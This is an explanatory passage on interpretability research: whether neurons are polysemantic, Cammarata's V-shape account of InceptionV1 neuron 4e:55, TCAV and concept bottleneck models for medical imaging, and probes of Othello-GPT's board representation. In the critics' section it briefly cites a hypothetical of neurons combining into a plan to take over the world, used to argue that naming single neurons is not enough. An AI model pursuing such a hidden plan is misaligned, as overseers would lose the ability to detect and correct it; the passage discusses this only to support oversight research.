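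Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Suppose one unit holds "cat plus car" and another holds "cat minus car". Both units respond to cats and cars, yet there are as many units as features, and half their sum gives "cat" exactly. The same post quotes Elhage and colleagues, who admit that the best validation of their toy models was whether the predictions fit what researchers had observed about polysemantic neurons. If researchers had misread those neurons, the toy models would still show that superposition is possible, but there would be less reason to think that it explains large networks.

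### A shared V shape

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that he and his colleagues misread neurons like the one that responds to cats and cars. The essay appeared on 15 October 2026 at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks. He had seen the grid of cats and cars hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what single thing it might show. He concluded that "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron," as quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*.

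Seen from the front, a cat's face narrows towards the chin. A car photographed at an angle has a similar outline, with two sides that meet at a corner. If this shape drives the neuron, other things with the same shape should activate it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes activate it, and that rounded shapes move the activation in the opposite direction. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* lists a dobermann's face and a snail's shell as images that do not activate it.

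The pool table is the most persuasive of these examples because it has no fur, eyes or headlights, so nobody who believed the 2020 description would have expected it to activate the neuron. The dobermann is less helpful because someone told that the neuron detects pointed things could easily have expected it to respond to a dog with a long muzzle.

Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics, the new version clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature underlying both. This is a weaker and more plausible claim than "it's not a cat and car neuron". It is compatible with the list in *Zoom In* and contradicts only the conclusion that its items have nothing in common.

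thezvi also quotes a broader claim, that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. Cammarata's advice for finding such descriptions is to imagine explaining the neuron to someone without using groups of nouns. This is a useful exercise, because people tend to sort photographs by the objects in them, and a network may sort them by outline or angle instead.

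Cammarata also rejects the other example from 2020, the car feature spread across dog neurons. If the network had stored a car feature there, some later neuron should recover it by combining the dog neurons in the right way, but he says none does. He adds that he never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

### Architecture, tools and branching neurons

We would not learn much about the rest of the network by reinterpreting one neuron. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames the network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and the connections between them), which he thinks made the later layers overflow. To test this, he retrained the network with newer designs that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99–100%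 of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret.

This is better evidence than the V shape because he changed the suspected cause and observed a different result. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If lack of space forces networks to pack unrelated things together, the small versions should have had more mixed neurons. He says their neurons covered broader categories instead, so that one neuron might respond to many kinds of car where a larger network had several neurons for particular kinds. Both findings still depend on who judges whether a neuron is easy to interpret, and on how strict they are.

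Poor tools and poor descriptions can also make a neuron look polysemantic. thezvi quotes an account of a neuron in a large language model that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some Bengali and to web addresses written in Base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits. The mixture looked arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the addresses and found "pr" words. The Bengali also fitted the pattern once he translated it.

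His main explanation for the neurons that still look mixed is what he calls recursive generalization. He compares a neuron to a branch that grows smaller branches during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself". Each step makes sense given the one before, but the phrase does not contain "iy", so anyone who saw only the first and last steps would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

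4e:55 supposedly responds to cats, cars and flames because they all have a V shape, whereas "iy" and "do it yourself" share no property and are connected by the order in which their neuron learned them. An explanation based on learning order needs more evidence, because with enough steps one can connect almost any two things. Researchers can save copies of a network during training and check whether the response to "diy" appeared between the other two. Cammarata says the pattern held everywhere he looked. A proper test would also count the neurons whose later meanings have no connection to the earlier ones.

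### What the critics dispute

The most enthusiastic readers called the essay a major moment in the history of science. Specialists were less impressed: Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. According to IBTimes UK, he thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic.

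Cammarata partly concedes this. His essay gives a preliminary estimate that about 90% of neurons in one language model have one main function, but he says the number depends on how strong an activation must be to count and on what one regards as "one thing". He doesn't think the number matters much and is more interested in why things share a neuron. That's reasonable, but it means the 90% can't support his argument by itself. thezvi, who admires the work, also points out that the 1.7% of neurons in Cammarata's 2023 project and the 90% now are not directly comparable.

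Nanda's second worry is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they have found everything. Hindustan Times gives the silly example of a neuron for pointed objects that, combined with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. A good name for each neuron is not enough, because a combination can have a meaning that none of its members has alone, just as seasonal income and monthly repayments were a problem for the lender only together. Head Topics also reports Nanda's view that a full understanding must explain how neurons connect into circuits.

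thezvi quotes Cammarata's argument that understanding accumulates as it does in a crossword. Each neuron someone explains limits what its neighbours can plausibly be doing, so a whole network may be easier to understand than one selected part. The idea is attractive, though he labels the strongest version of it highly speculative. Its weakness is that a wrong explanation of one neuron can also lead to wrong explanations of its neighbours, as a wrong answer does in a crossword.

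Christopher Potts of Stanford University was harsher. He said the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, but "hunch" seems unfair to the retraining experiments, even if one doubts the V shape.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. His figure is about how much researchers have explained so far, while Cammarata's claim is about how hard the rest will be, so the figure doesn't directly contradict the essay. Still, a reader who concluded from the essay that researchers now understand how these models work would be badly mistaken.

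*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper co-written by Cammarata, gave a fuller answer to Nanda on 10 November. It groups a neuron's responses by the circuits they take part in and tests written descriptions by using them to predict activations. The paper is about language models and does not settle what 4e:55 detects, but it does state that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, which the original essay's title does not suggest.

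### A common cause or a loose label

People may be reading the V into a handful of examples, as they did with themes in BERT. If 4e:55 had responded to cats and bicycles, someone might have proposed that it detects two round parts side by side, such as eyes or wheels. So finding a shared shape is weak evidence that the shape causes the activation.

A label can also be so broad that it predicts little. Suppose, with invented figures, that 4e:55 responds strongly to 1% of photographs and that all of these contain a V. If 30% of all photographs contain a V, a person who uses the label "V shape" to predict strong activations will be right about once in 30 attempts. Suppose also that cat faces and car fronts appear in 4% of photographs and account for four-fifths of the strong activations. The clumsier label "cat faces and car fronts" will then be right once in five attempts. It misses a fifth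 of the strong activations, but it is a much better guide. "V shape" could still be the better label if it included enough detail, such as the angle, the size and which way the point faces.

The "pr" neuron has a more precise label than "V shape". Two people who decode a web address will agree on whether it contains those letters, but they may disagree on whether the dobermann has a V shape.

Several tests could separate the two descriptions of 4e:55. In the simplest, researchers would sort new photographs into four groups before seeing the activations: cats and cars with and without a clear V, and other objects with and without one. If the V shape is what makes the neuron respond to both cats and cars, a curled-up sleeping cat should activate it much less than a cat facing the camera, and a flame, which has a V, should activate it more than a snail, which doesn't. If only the objects matter,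 the flame should not activate it. The revised essay suggests that both matter, in which case a cat with a V should activate it most.

Covering parts of a photograph would test the 2020 argument more directly. If the neuron responds to eyes and whiskers, as Olah and colleagues thought, hiding them while leaving the outline of the head should greatly reduce the activation. If Cammarata's account is right, hiding the outline should reduce it more. Drawings would also help, as they did for curves. A researcher could draw a bare V and vary its angle until the neuron stopped responding.

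None of this would show how the network computes the activation, which requires tracing the weights back to earlier layers. If 4e:55 receives its input from one group of neurons for cat heads and a separate group for car fronts, the V shape in the label may be a coincidence. If both responses depend on the same earlier detectors of slanting outlines, the V shape helps produce the activation, and switching off those detectors should weaken the response to both cats and cars. A sparse autoencoder would not distinguish these cases, because it could split the neuron's activity into a cat part and a car part in either one.

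Researchers should also control for people's skill at finding patterns. They could mix the top photographs from two unrelated neurons and ask people what the photographs have in common. If people often gave an answer as convincing as "V shape", then an expert's five-second insight would be much weaker evidence.

### Can people predict a neuron from its pictures?

Researchers have measured how much such pictures help people, generally without asking them to name what they see. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with neurons from InceptionV1. Participants saw pictures that activated a neuron very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. They were right 82% of the time with artificial images from feature visualisation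 and 92% of the time with real photographs, which the researchers had included as a baseline. Guessing would give 50%. Participants were also faster and more confident with photographs, and both lay participants and experts did better with them.

These scores are high, but the task is easy in one respect, because the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the neuron's range. Someone who had seen the grid for 4e:55 would choose a cat over a snail's shell whether they thought the neuron responded to cats and cars, thought it responded to V shapes, or had no theory. To tell the labels apart, the researchers would have needed to offer a choice such as one between a pointed flame and a sleeping cat.

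A second study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), tested something closer to causal understanding. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different part, and had to say which patch changed the neuron's activation more. Participants who had seen no pictures of what the neuron responds to were right 60% of the time, presumably because covering the main object is usually a good guess. Those who had seen such pictures were right about two-thirds of the time, and it made little difference whether the pictures were artificial images or photographs. So people who can recognise what activates a neuron often can't say which part of the image is responsible, which is the point on which the two accounts of 4e:55 differ.

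In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) altered networks so that feature visualisation produced artificial images with patterns unrelated to how the neurons behaved on ordinary photographs. They also found that unaltered networks process the artificial images differently from real ones. The whiskers and headlights in the images for 4e:55 may therefore not show what the neuron responds to in photographs. This weakens the 2020 argument against a shared feature, and equally any argument for the V that relies on the artificial images.

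Later results cast doubt on Cammarata's optimism about newer designs. In 2023, Zimmermann and two colleagues collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 neurons from nine image models, using a task like the one in the first study. None of the models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the more recent ones seemed, if anything, harder. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with an automatic measure that agreed well with human results. Across 835 models, those that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable neurons.

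These findings may not conflict. The models in these studies differed in many ways, while Cammarata changed the architecture and kept the size and data the same. The measures also differ, since a researcher who studies a neuron at length may find a pattern that a participant misses in a few seconds. But researchers could use the human task to test his retrained networks. If the last layers are almost entirely legible, participants with no ties to Goodfire should score clearly higher on them than on those of the original InceptionV1.

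## An eye-disease classifier explained in doctors' own terms

Researchers can start with a concept people already have and look for traces of it in the network, instead of studying the pictures that activate a neuron, inventing a description and checking whether it fits. This approach suits medicine because doctors have agreed names for the signs they look for.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the retina. It is treatable but can cause blindness. Doctors grade it from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe) by checking a photograph of the back of the eye for signs such as microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and scars from earlier laser treatment. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested whether a network that assigns these grades relied on the same signs as doctors. They called their method Testing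 with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV).

### From example photographs to a score

TCAV treats a sign as a direction in the activations of one layer. For microaneurysms, the steps are:

1. Collect photographs that show microaneurysms, along with some random photographs for comparison.
2. Run them all through the network and record the layer's activations.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. This classifier is a simple probe, a small model trained to read a chosen fact from a network's activations.
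4. Take the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the microaneurysm side. This is the concept activation vector, v.
5. For every photograph of a given grade, check whether a small step along v raises the network's score for that grade.

The last step uses a gradient:

S(x) = ∇hₖ(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of activations for photograph x, and hₖ is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a score for grade k. The gradient ∇hₖ lists how quickly the score rises with each activation. Multiplying it by v entry by entry and adding up the results gives the rate at which the score rises along v. The TCAV score is the share of photographs for which this rate is positive:

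TCAV = (grade-k photographs with S(x) > 0) / (all grade-k photographs)

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and v = (0.6, 0.8). A photograph with gradient (0.5, −0.2) gives S = 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, which is positive, so it counts towards the TCAV score. A photograph with gradient (0.1, −0.3) gives S = 0.06 − 0.24 = −0.18, so it doesn't count. If 70 of 100 photographs count, the score is 0.7. The gradient can differ between photographs because the later layers are non-linear, so the effect of a sign may depend on what else is in the eye.

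Any two sets of photographs will produce a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores consistently differ from 0.5. In an ordinary image classifier, a high score for "dotted" as a feature of zebras failed this check.

They also tested the method on a problem with a known answer. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed in each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. A network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed whether it had relied on the object or the caption, and the TCAV scores closely matched this result. Fifty people tried to judge which one a network had relied on from saliency maps, a kind of attribution that highlights important pixels. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing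 would give 50%, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Nobody in the experiment used TCAV scores, so it is evidence against saliency maps but doesn't show that TCAV helps people.

### What the scores showed about the model's errors

For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors associate with that grade and a low score to an irrelevant one. For grade 1, the mildest form of the disease, microaneurysms had a high score, as they should, but so did HMA, a category of aneurysms more typical of grade 2. The network also often misclassified grade 1 cases as grade 2. The doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight for grade 1.

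Discussing a network in these terms is useful, and a heat map of pixels would probably not have prompted the discussion. But the TCAV score is less closely connected to the error than it seems. A high TCAV score for grade 1 means that more HMA raises the network's score for grade 1, which on its own would push a mild case towards the correct answer. HMA would explain the mistakes only if it raised the score for grade 2 by more. TCAV can't show this because it measures how often a score rises, not by how much. A sign that raised the score by a tiny amount in every photograph would get the maximum TCAV score of 1. A more convincing test would be to reduce the activations along the HMA direction for the wrongly graded eyes and see whether the grade drops from 2 to 1.

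### When a sign is not a single direction

TCAV assumes that a flat boundary can separate the examples with a sign from those without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, explain with four animals why this may fail. Here is a version with invented numbers, in which the last hidden layer has two neurons:

| Animal | Activations | Striped? |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | Yes |
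| Zebra | (−1, −1) | Yes |
| Lion | (1, −1) | No |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | No |

A weighted sum can pick out any one of these animals, which is all the network's training requires. But no weighted sum separates the striped animals from the others, because the layout is the same as in the XOR problem. Stripes are therefore represented non-linearly, and a linear classifier cannot provide a sensible direction for them. Something similar could happen in the eye model if a sign looked different in mild and severe disease and so formed two separate clusters.

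Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. They treat the concept as present when a set of activations lies closer to the examples with the concept than to the examples without it. In practice they use a support vector classifier, which can draw a curved boundary with less computation. On handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, they could recognise concepts in new examples substantially better with these regions than with flat boundaries, especially in later layers.

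They also replace the TCAV score with the share of a class's examples that fall inside the region. The correlation between this share and the true share of examples showing the concept was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV. The comparison is rather unfair to TCAV, which measures whether a concept affects the output, whereas the new score measures whether the concept is present. If the network detected stripes but didn't use them to classify zebras, the new score would still be high.

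Their medical example doesn't need the curved boundary. They trained a network to predict deaths among 171,942 men with prostate cancer, then looked inside it for the five grades that doctors use to judge how likely the cancer is to spread. Flat boundaries identified the grades with 90–100% accuracy. The network's inputs didn't include the grades, but they did include the two scores that determine them, so it would be worth checking how accurately the same classifier identifies the grades from the raw inputs before concluding that the network learned them.

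Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, keep the question of effect and let the direction change from one example to the next. They retrain part of a copy of the network to predict the concept, which gives a function g of the activations, and then compute

CG = (∇g · ∇hₖ) / ‖∇g‖²

With a single activation, this is ordinary division. If a small increase in the activation raises the class score at a rate of 6 and the concept at a rate of 2, the score rises by 3 per unit of the concept. With many activations, there are many ways to increase a concept, and the formula uses the most direct one.

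In the table of animals, let g be the product of the two activations, which is 1 for striped animals and −1 for the others. Its gradient is (1, 1) at the tiger and (−1, −1) at the zebra. If the tiger score is the sum of the activations and the zebra score is minus that sum, CG is 1 for both. So stripes count in favour of both animals, a result no fixed v could give because "more stripes" points in opposite directions for them.

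On an artificial problem where the true effects were known, Concept Gradient's squared error was about a tenth of the best TCAV version's. Bai and colleagues also used Concept Gradient to rank 112 attributes for each photograph in a bird dataset, using three networks. The top 30 contained about 98% of the attributes the bird had, compared with 61–73% for TCAV. These figures again measure how well a method finds the attributes that are present. A network might recognise a species by its beak alone, and a faithful explanation would then score worse for ranking the wings low.

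TCAV has a more basic problem, even where a flat boundary works. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) computed vectors for 32 concepts in one network from two different collections of labelled photographs. Most of the vectors recognised their concept well, but the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Two hospitals with different cameras and patients might therefore get different explanations of the same eye model. The researchers recommend using examples that resemble the network's training data.

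### Building the signs into the network

Designers can force a network to use a doctor's concepts instead of searching for them once it is finished. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) does this with knee X-rays. The task was to grade arthritis on a four-level scale, and radiologists had already rated ten signs in each image, including bone spurs and joint narrowing. One layer of the network has ten neurons, each trained to match the rating for one sign. The layers after this bottleneck receive only those ten numbers.

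This did not reduce accuracy in grading knees. The best bottleneck versions had a typical error of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. Their error in predicting the signs was 0.53, compared with 0.68 for linear probes on the ordinary network. Knees are a favourable case because radiologists use these signs to assign the grade. On a bird dataset with 200 species, the best bottleneck version named the wrong species 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

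A bottleneck also lets a doctor correct the signs the model predicts. If the network has mistaken a flaw in the image for a bone spur, she can change that value and see the new grade at once. This gives a counterfactual explanation like the farmer's, but in terms of signs rather than pixels. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten predicted signs with the radiologists' ratings, the error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. However, a program copied those ratings from the dataset, and no doctor used the model during the test. The researchers say careful human studies are needed to find out whether a radiologist and the model do better together than either does alone.

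One result in the same experiments was a warning. Training can minimise a combined error:

total error = grade error + λ × (sum of the errors on the signs)

Replacing the ten neurons' values with the correct ones improved the grades when λ was 1. When λ was 0.01, training did little to make the neurons represent what they were named for, and the same corrections made the grades slightly worse.

### What else the scores can carry

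Suppose two knees both have a bone spur, and the network outputs 0.9 for the one with severe arthritis and 0.7 for the other. Both values round to "yes", so both predictions count as correct, but the next layer can use the difference to predict severity. Researchers call this leakage. The doctor sees the same sign scored differently, with no explanation. If she confirms the spurs by setting both values to 1, she unknowingly deletes the information about severity.

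*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that hides the name of a basketball team in its value for "young" because the team helps it to predict "male". Since leakage doesn't reduce accuracy, it is easy to miss. A formal definition in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) compares the predicted value Ĉ of a concept with its true value C. There is leakage about the final answer Y if

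I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to round each value to yes or no before passing it on. In the knee example, both spurs become 1 and the difference between them disappears. The network could then pass extra information through a sign only by getting that sign wrong, which would lower its accuracy.

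A hospital should not yet accept a low leakage score as proof that a model uses only the signs on its list. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck model, about 0.1 for two more elaborate designs and 0.002 for a fourth. The fourth scores so low because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. Each figure comes from a single training run. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tests its own measure mainly on synthetic data and leaves real datasets to future work.

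Some designs add a bypass that carries information from the image around the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* points out that cutting off this extra information can make predictions substantially worse. If the list of signs is incomplete, a strict bottleneck could therefore lead to worse diagnoses, which few patients would accept in exchange for a simpler explanation. With an open bypass, the doctor at least knows that the diagnosis may not rest on the signs alone. But as Koh and colleagues note, the bypass also undermines her corrections, because it may carry its own information about the sign she has just changed.

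### What people do with a list of concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people online, most with little knowledge of machine learning, to tick which concepts they could see in a photograph. Weighted sums of the ticked concepts were then used to predict which of four possible answers the model had given. With 8 concepts on the list, people found 72% of those present and took a median of 17 seconds per picture. With 32, they found 57% and took 46 seconds. The predictions were correct about 64% of the time, regardless of the list's length. People who saw only example pictures guessed the model's answer correctly 60% of the time and were faster.

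The researchers recommend using at most 32 concepts, mostly based on participants' preferences. Among participants, 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% wanted 64. Accuracy does not change suddenly at 32. The knee model's ten signs are well within the limit, but the bird model's 112 attributes far exceed it.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such lists improve decisions. The 705 participants judged either whether emails were fraudulent or which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. The model used six concepts and was right on eight of every ten items.

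| Help from the model | Correct on emails | Correct on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

Some kind of help was clearly useful, but showing the concepts produced no significant overall gain over showing the model's answer alone in either task. The concepts did help people resist bad advice about emails. When the model was wrong, 68% of judgements were correct with the concepts visible, compared with 55% with the answer alone.

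About a third of the participants who could change the concepts never did. Excluding them raised accuracy on sparrows to 86%, just enough for a significant advantage over showing the answer alone. The remaining participants may have been more motivated, although the same exclusion made no difference for emails. Participants also changed only about a third of the concepts the model got wrong on sparrows, and fewer on emails. The program that corrected the knee model never missed a wrong concept, so its results probably overestimate what people would achieve.

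Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when people find the task difficult and the concepts easy to recognise. An experienced eye specialist may find the task easy, so concepts might be more useful to a nurse or family doctor who can spot a microaneurysm but is unsure of the grade. This is a guess, and evidence from clinicians would be better. A 2025 study by Furby and colleagues tested a bottleneck model with people with expertise in dermatology. According to Bogani and colleagues, the study had no group that worked without the model and none that saw only the model's answer, so it can't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of having any help.

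### The signs nobody asked about

TCAV can test only the concepts for which someone has collected examples. Suppose the clinic treating the most severe cases uses a camera that leaves a faint mark at the edge of each photograph. The network could learn to use the mark to predict severe disease. Every sign on the doctors' list might still get a sensible score, and nobody would think to collect photographs of the mark. Unlike Shapley values, TCAV scores don't add up to a known total, so nobody can tell from them that a concept is missing.

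*ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) is a tool that suggests candidate concepts to people without machine-learning expertise. It cuts images into patches, groups patches with similar activations and uses TCAV to discard groups with no influence on the network's predictions. Users can see, for example, that a network responds to the same white fur in Samoyed dogs and white wolves, and can attach their own notes to each group. A patch-based search might well find a mark at the edge of a photograph, but it would have more trouble with something spread over the whole image, such as a slight difference in colour between two cameras.

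*Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez, 2024) presents a method that gives experts several sets of concepts to choose from. On health records, the method found four of five predefined concepts without labels. But letting experts pick the set that best matches their expectations favours what they already believe, and a network may use concepts that no doctor has a name for.

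## A game-playing network that tracks the Othello board

To look for a medical sign inside a network, someone has to collect and label photographs that show it. Labels are much easier to get for a board game, because a short program can work out the state of every square after any list of moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) took advantage of this with Othello in *Emergent World Representations*.

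Their network, Othello-GPT, is a small language model whose "words" are the 60 squares on which a player can place a disc. (The other four squares hold discs from the start.) Each training example is a list of moves, and the network learns to predict a legal next move. It receives no rules, no picture of the board and no information about which squares are neighbours. Unlike the chess program AlphaZero, it isn't trained to win.

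After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It can't simply have memorised the games. Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it, and a network trained on the remaining games still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

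### A disc flipped twice

In Othello, every move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then flip to that colour. Letters name the rows here and numbers name the columns. At the start, D4 and E5 are black, and D5 and E4 are white. Here is a legal game of three moves:

| Move | Effect on D4 | Colour of D4 |
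|---|---|---|
| Black plays E3 | None, although E4 flips | Black |
| White plays D3 | D3 and D5 trap it along the row | White |
| Black plays C5 | C5 and E3 trap it along the diagonal | Black |

If Black had opened with F4 instead, D3 and C5 would both still be legal, and D3 would still turn D4 white. But E3 would be empty, so C5 would not trap D4, which would stay white. The opening move at E3 has no effect on D4 when it is played, but it changes what C5 does to D4 later, so no fixed score for C5 can express that move's effect.

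Later in a game, a disc may have flipped many times, and each flip depended on the colours of a whole line of discs that may have flipped before too. The colour of a square is therefore a highly non-linear function of the moves. Whether a square is occupied is much simpler, since it depends only on whether the square appears in the list of moves. An attribution could correctly give high scores to E3, D3 and C5, but the reader still couldn't tell from those scores that D4 is now black.

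### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from each layer's activations whether a square was black, white or empty. The linear probes used weighted sums of the activations, while the non-linear ones had a hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The table shows the lowest error each kind of probe reached in any layer. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

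| Othello-GPT | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The non-linear probe was much more accurate on the trained network than on the untrained one, while the linear probe was only slightly more accurate. This shows that the non-linear probe could not work out the board from just any activations. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, and does so non-linearly.

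They then tested whether the network uses this representation. To turn a white disc black, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output matched the altered board, and repeated this in the later layers. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, and the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. These impossible boards are the best evidence that the network uses the representation, since its training games can't have included them.

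The same intervention can attribute the network's predictions to squares instead of moves. Li and colleagues altered each square in turn and measured how much less likely a chosen move became. In the network trained on random games, the largest drops came from altering precisely the discs that made the move legal. In the one trained on championship games, many other squares mattered as well, which makes sense because good strategy depends on more than legality. They suggest that an experienced Othello player could guess the first network's goal from maps of these drops alone, which is plausible, but they report no test with players.

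### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler way to read the same network. They labelled each piece "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of "black" or "white". A linear probe trained on these labels classified 99.6% of squares correctly in its best layer. With the black and white labels, a linear probe reached 75.0% and a non-linear one 98.7%.

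E5 shows why the labels matter. It stays black throughout the three-move game, but its label is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's. Suppose, as a simplification, that a layer holds two numbers: r, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and t, which is +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's.

| Disc | Turn | t | r | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black's | +1 | +1 | Mine |
| Black | White's | −1 | −1 | Yours |
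| White | Black's | +1 | −1 | Yours |
| White | White's | −1 | +1 | Mine |

A probe for "mine" only has to read r, but a probe for "black" needs a hidden layer because it has to compute whether r and t have the same sign, which is the XOR problem again. The network therefore represents black and white non-linearly, as Li and colleagues said, while still representing the board linearly, as Nanda and colleagues said.

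The relative labels suit the game because a move by either player is legal only if the new disc traps "yours" between "mine". With black and white labels, the network would need two versions of every rule. Nanda and colleagues call the relative labels perfectly sensible in hindsight, and warn researchers against projecting their preconceptions onto a network. They also ask how to describe a neuron that stores the square of a distance, since it represents distance non-linearly but represents squared distance, the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity, linearly.

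If a familiar concept needs a complicated probe, a less familiar concept may need only a simple one. In the eye model, for example, a medical sign that no flat boundary can separate might combine two simpler quantities, although doctors might not have names for them.

The linear version also makes the network easier to steer. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a disc by adding the "mine" direction to the activations, without a step-by-step search, and the predictions then averaged 0.10 errors. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which gave an average of 0.02 errors. Without an intervention, the average was about 2.7 in both tests. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe with the relative labels succeeds even when Othello-GPT has only one layer.

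### One board, many rules

Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT does not always work out the whole board before applying the rules of the game to it. They compared the earliest layer in which the probes had every square right with the earliest layer in which the network's predicted moves were all correct. From about move 30, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board.

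The network still uses its internal representation of the board late in the game, even though simpler cues may be enough by then, such as whether discs surround an empty square. These cues may be enough because more of the empty squares tend to be legal moves. When Nanda and colleagues altered the representation in late positions, the network's predictions had an average of only 0.112 errors when checked against the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 1.988 without the change.

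There is also evidence that the second step consists of many small rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees to find neurons that follow explicit rules about the board. It builds on 2024 work by Lin and colleagues, who found many such neurons. One such rule might be "C5 is legal if it is empty, D5 is yours and E5 is mine". With enough of these rules, a network could find the legal moves without a general procedure for searching along a line.

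Whether a single move is legal depends only on the lines that pass through its square, which is why a rule about three squares can be useful. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) stresses that legality depends on discs across the entire board, but this is true only of the full list of legal moves.

The local rules are consistent with the board representation, because they depend on who owns each disc. But a collection of rules fails wherever a rule is missing, perhaps on an unusually long line of discs, whereas a general procedure would work in any position. Saying that the network tracks the board is a good description of what its activations represent, but it explains little about how the network chooses a move.

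For the same reason, good play alone cannot establish whether a network tracks the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) re-tested the idea with other methods and found that language models predicted the next move well after training on enough games, but a model with a large collection of local rules could also do that.

### When the probe does the work

A probe can predict the board accurately even if the network never computes it. The list of moves determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could compute every square itself, given any activations from which the list can be recovered. More flexible probes are more likely to do this.

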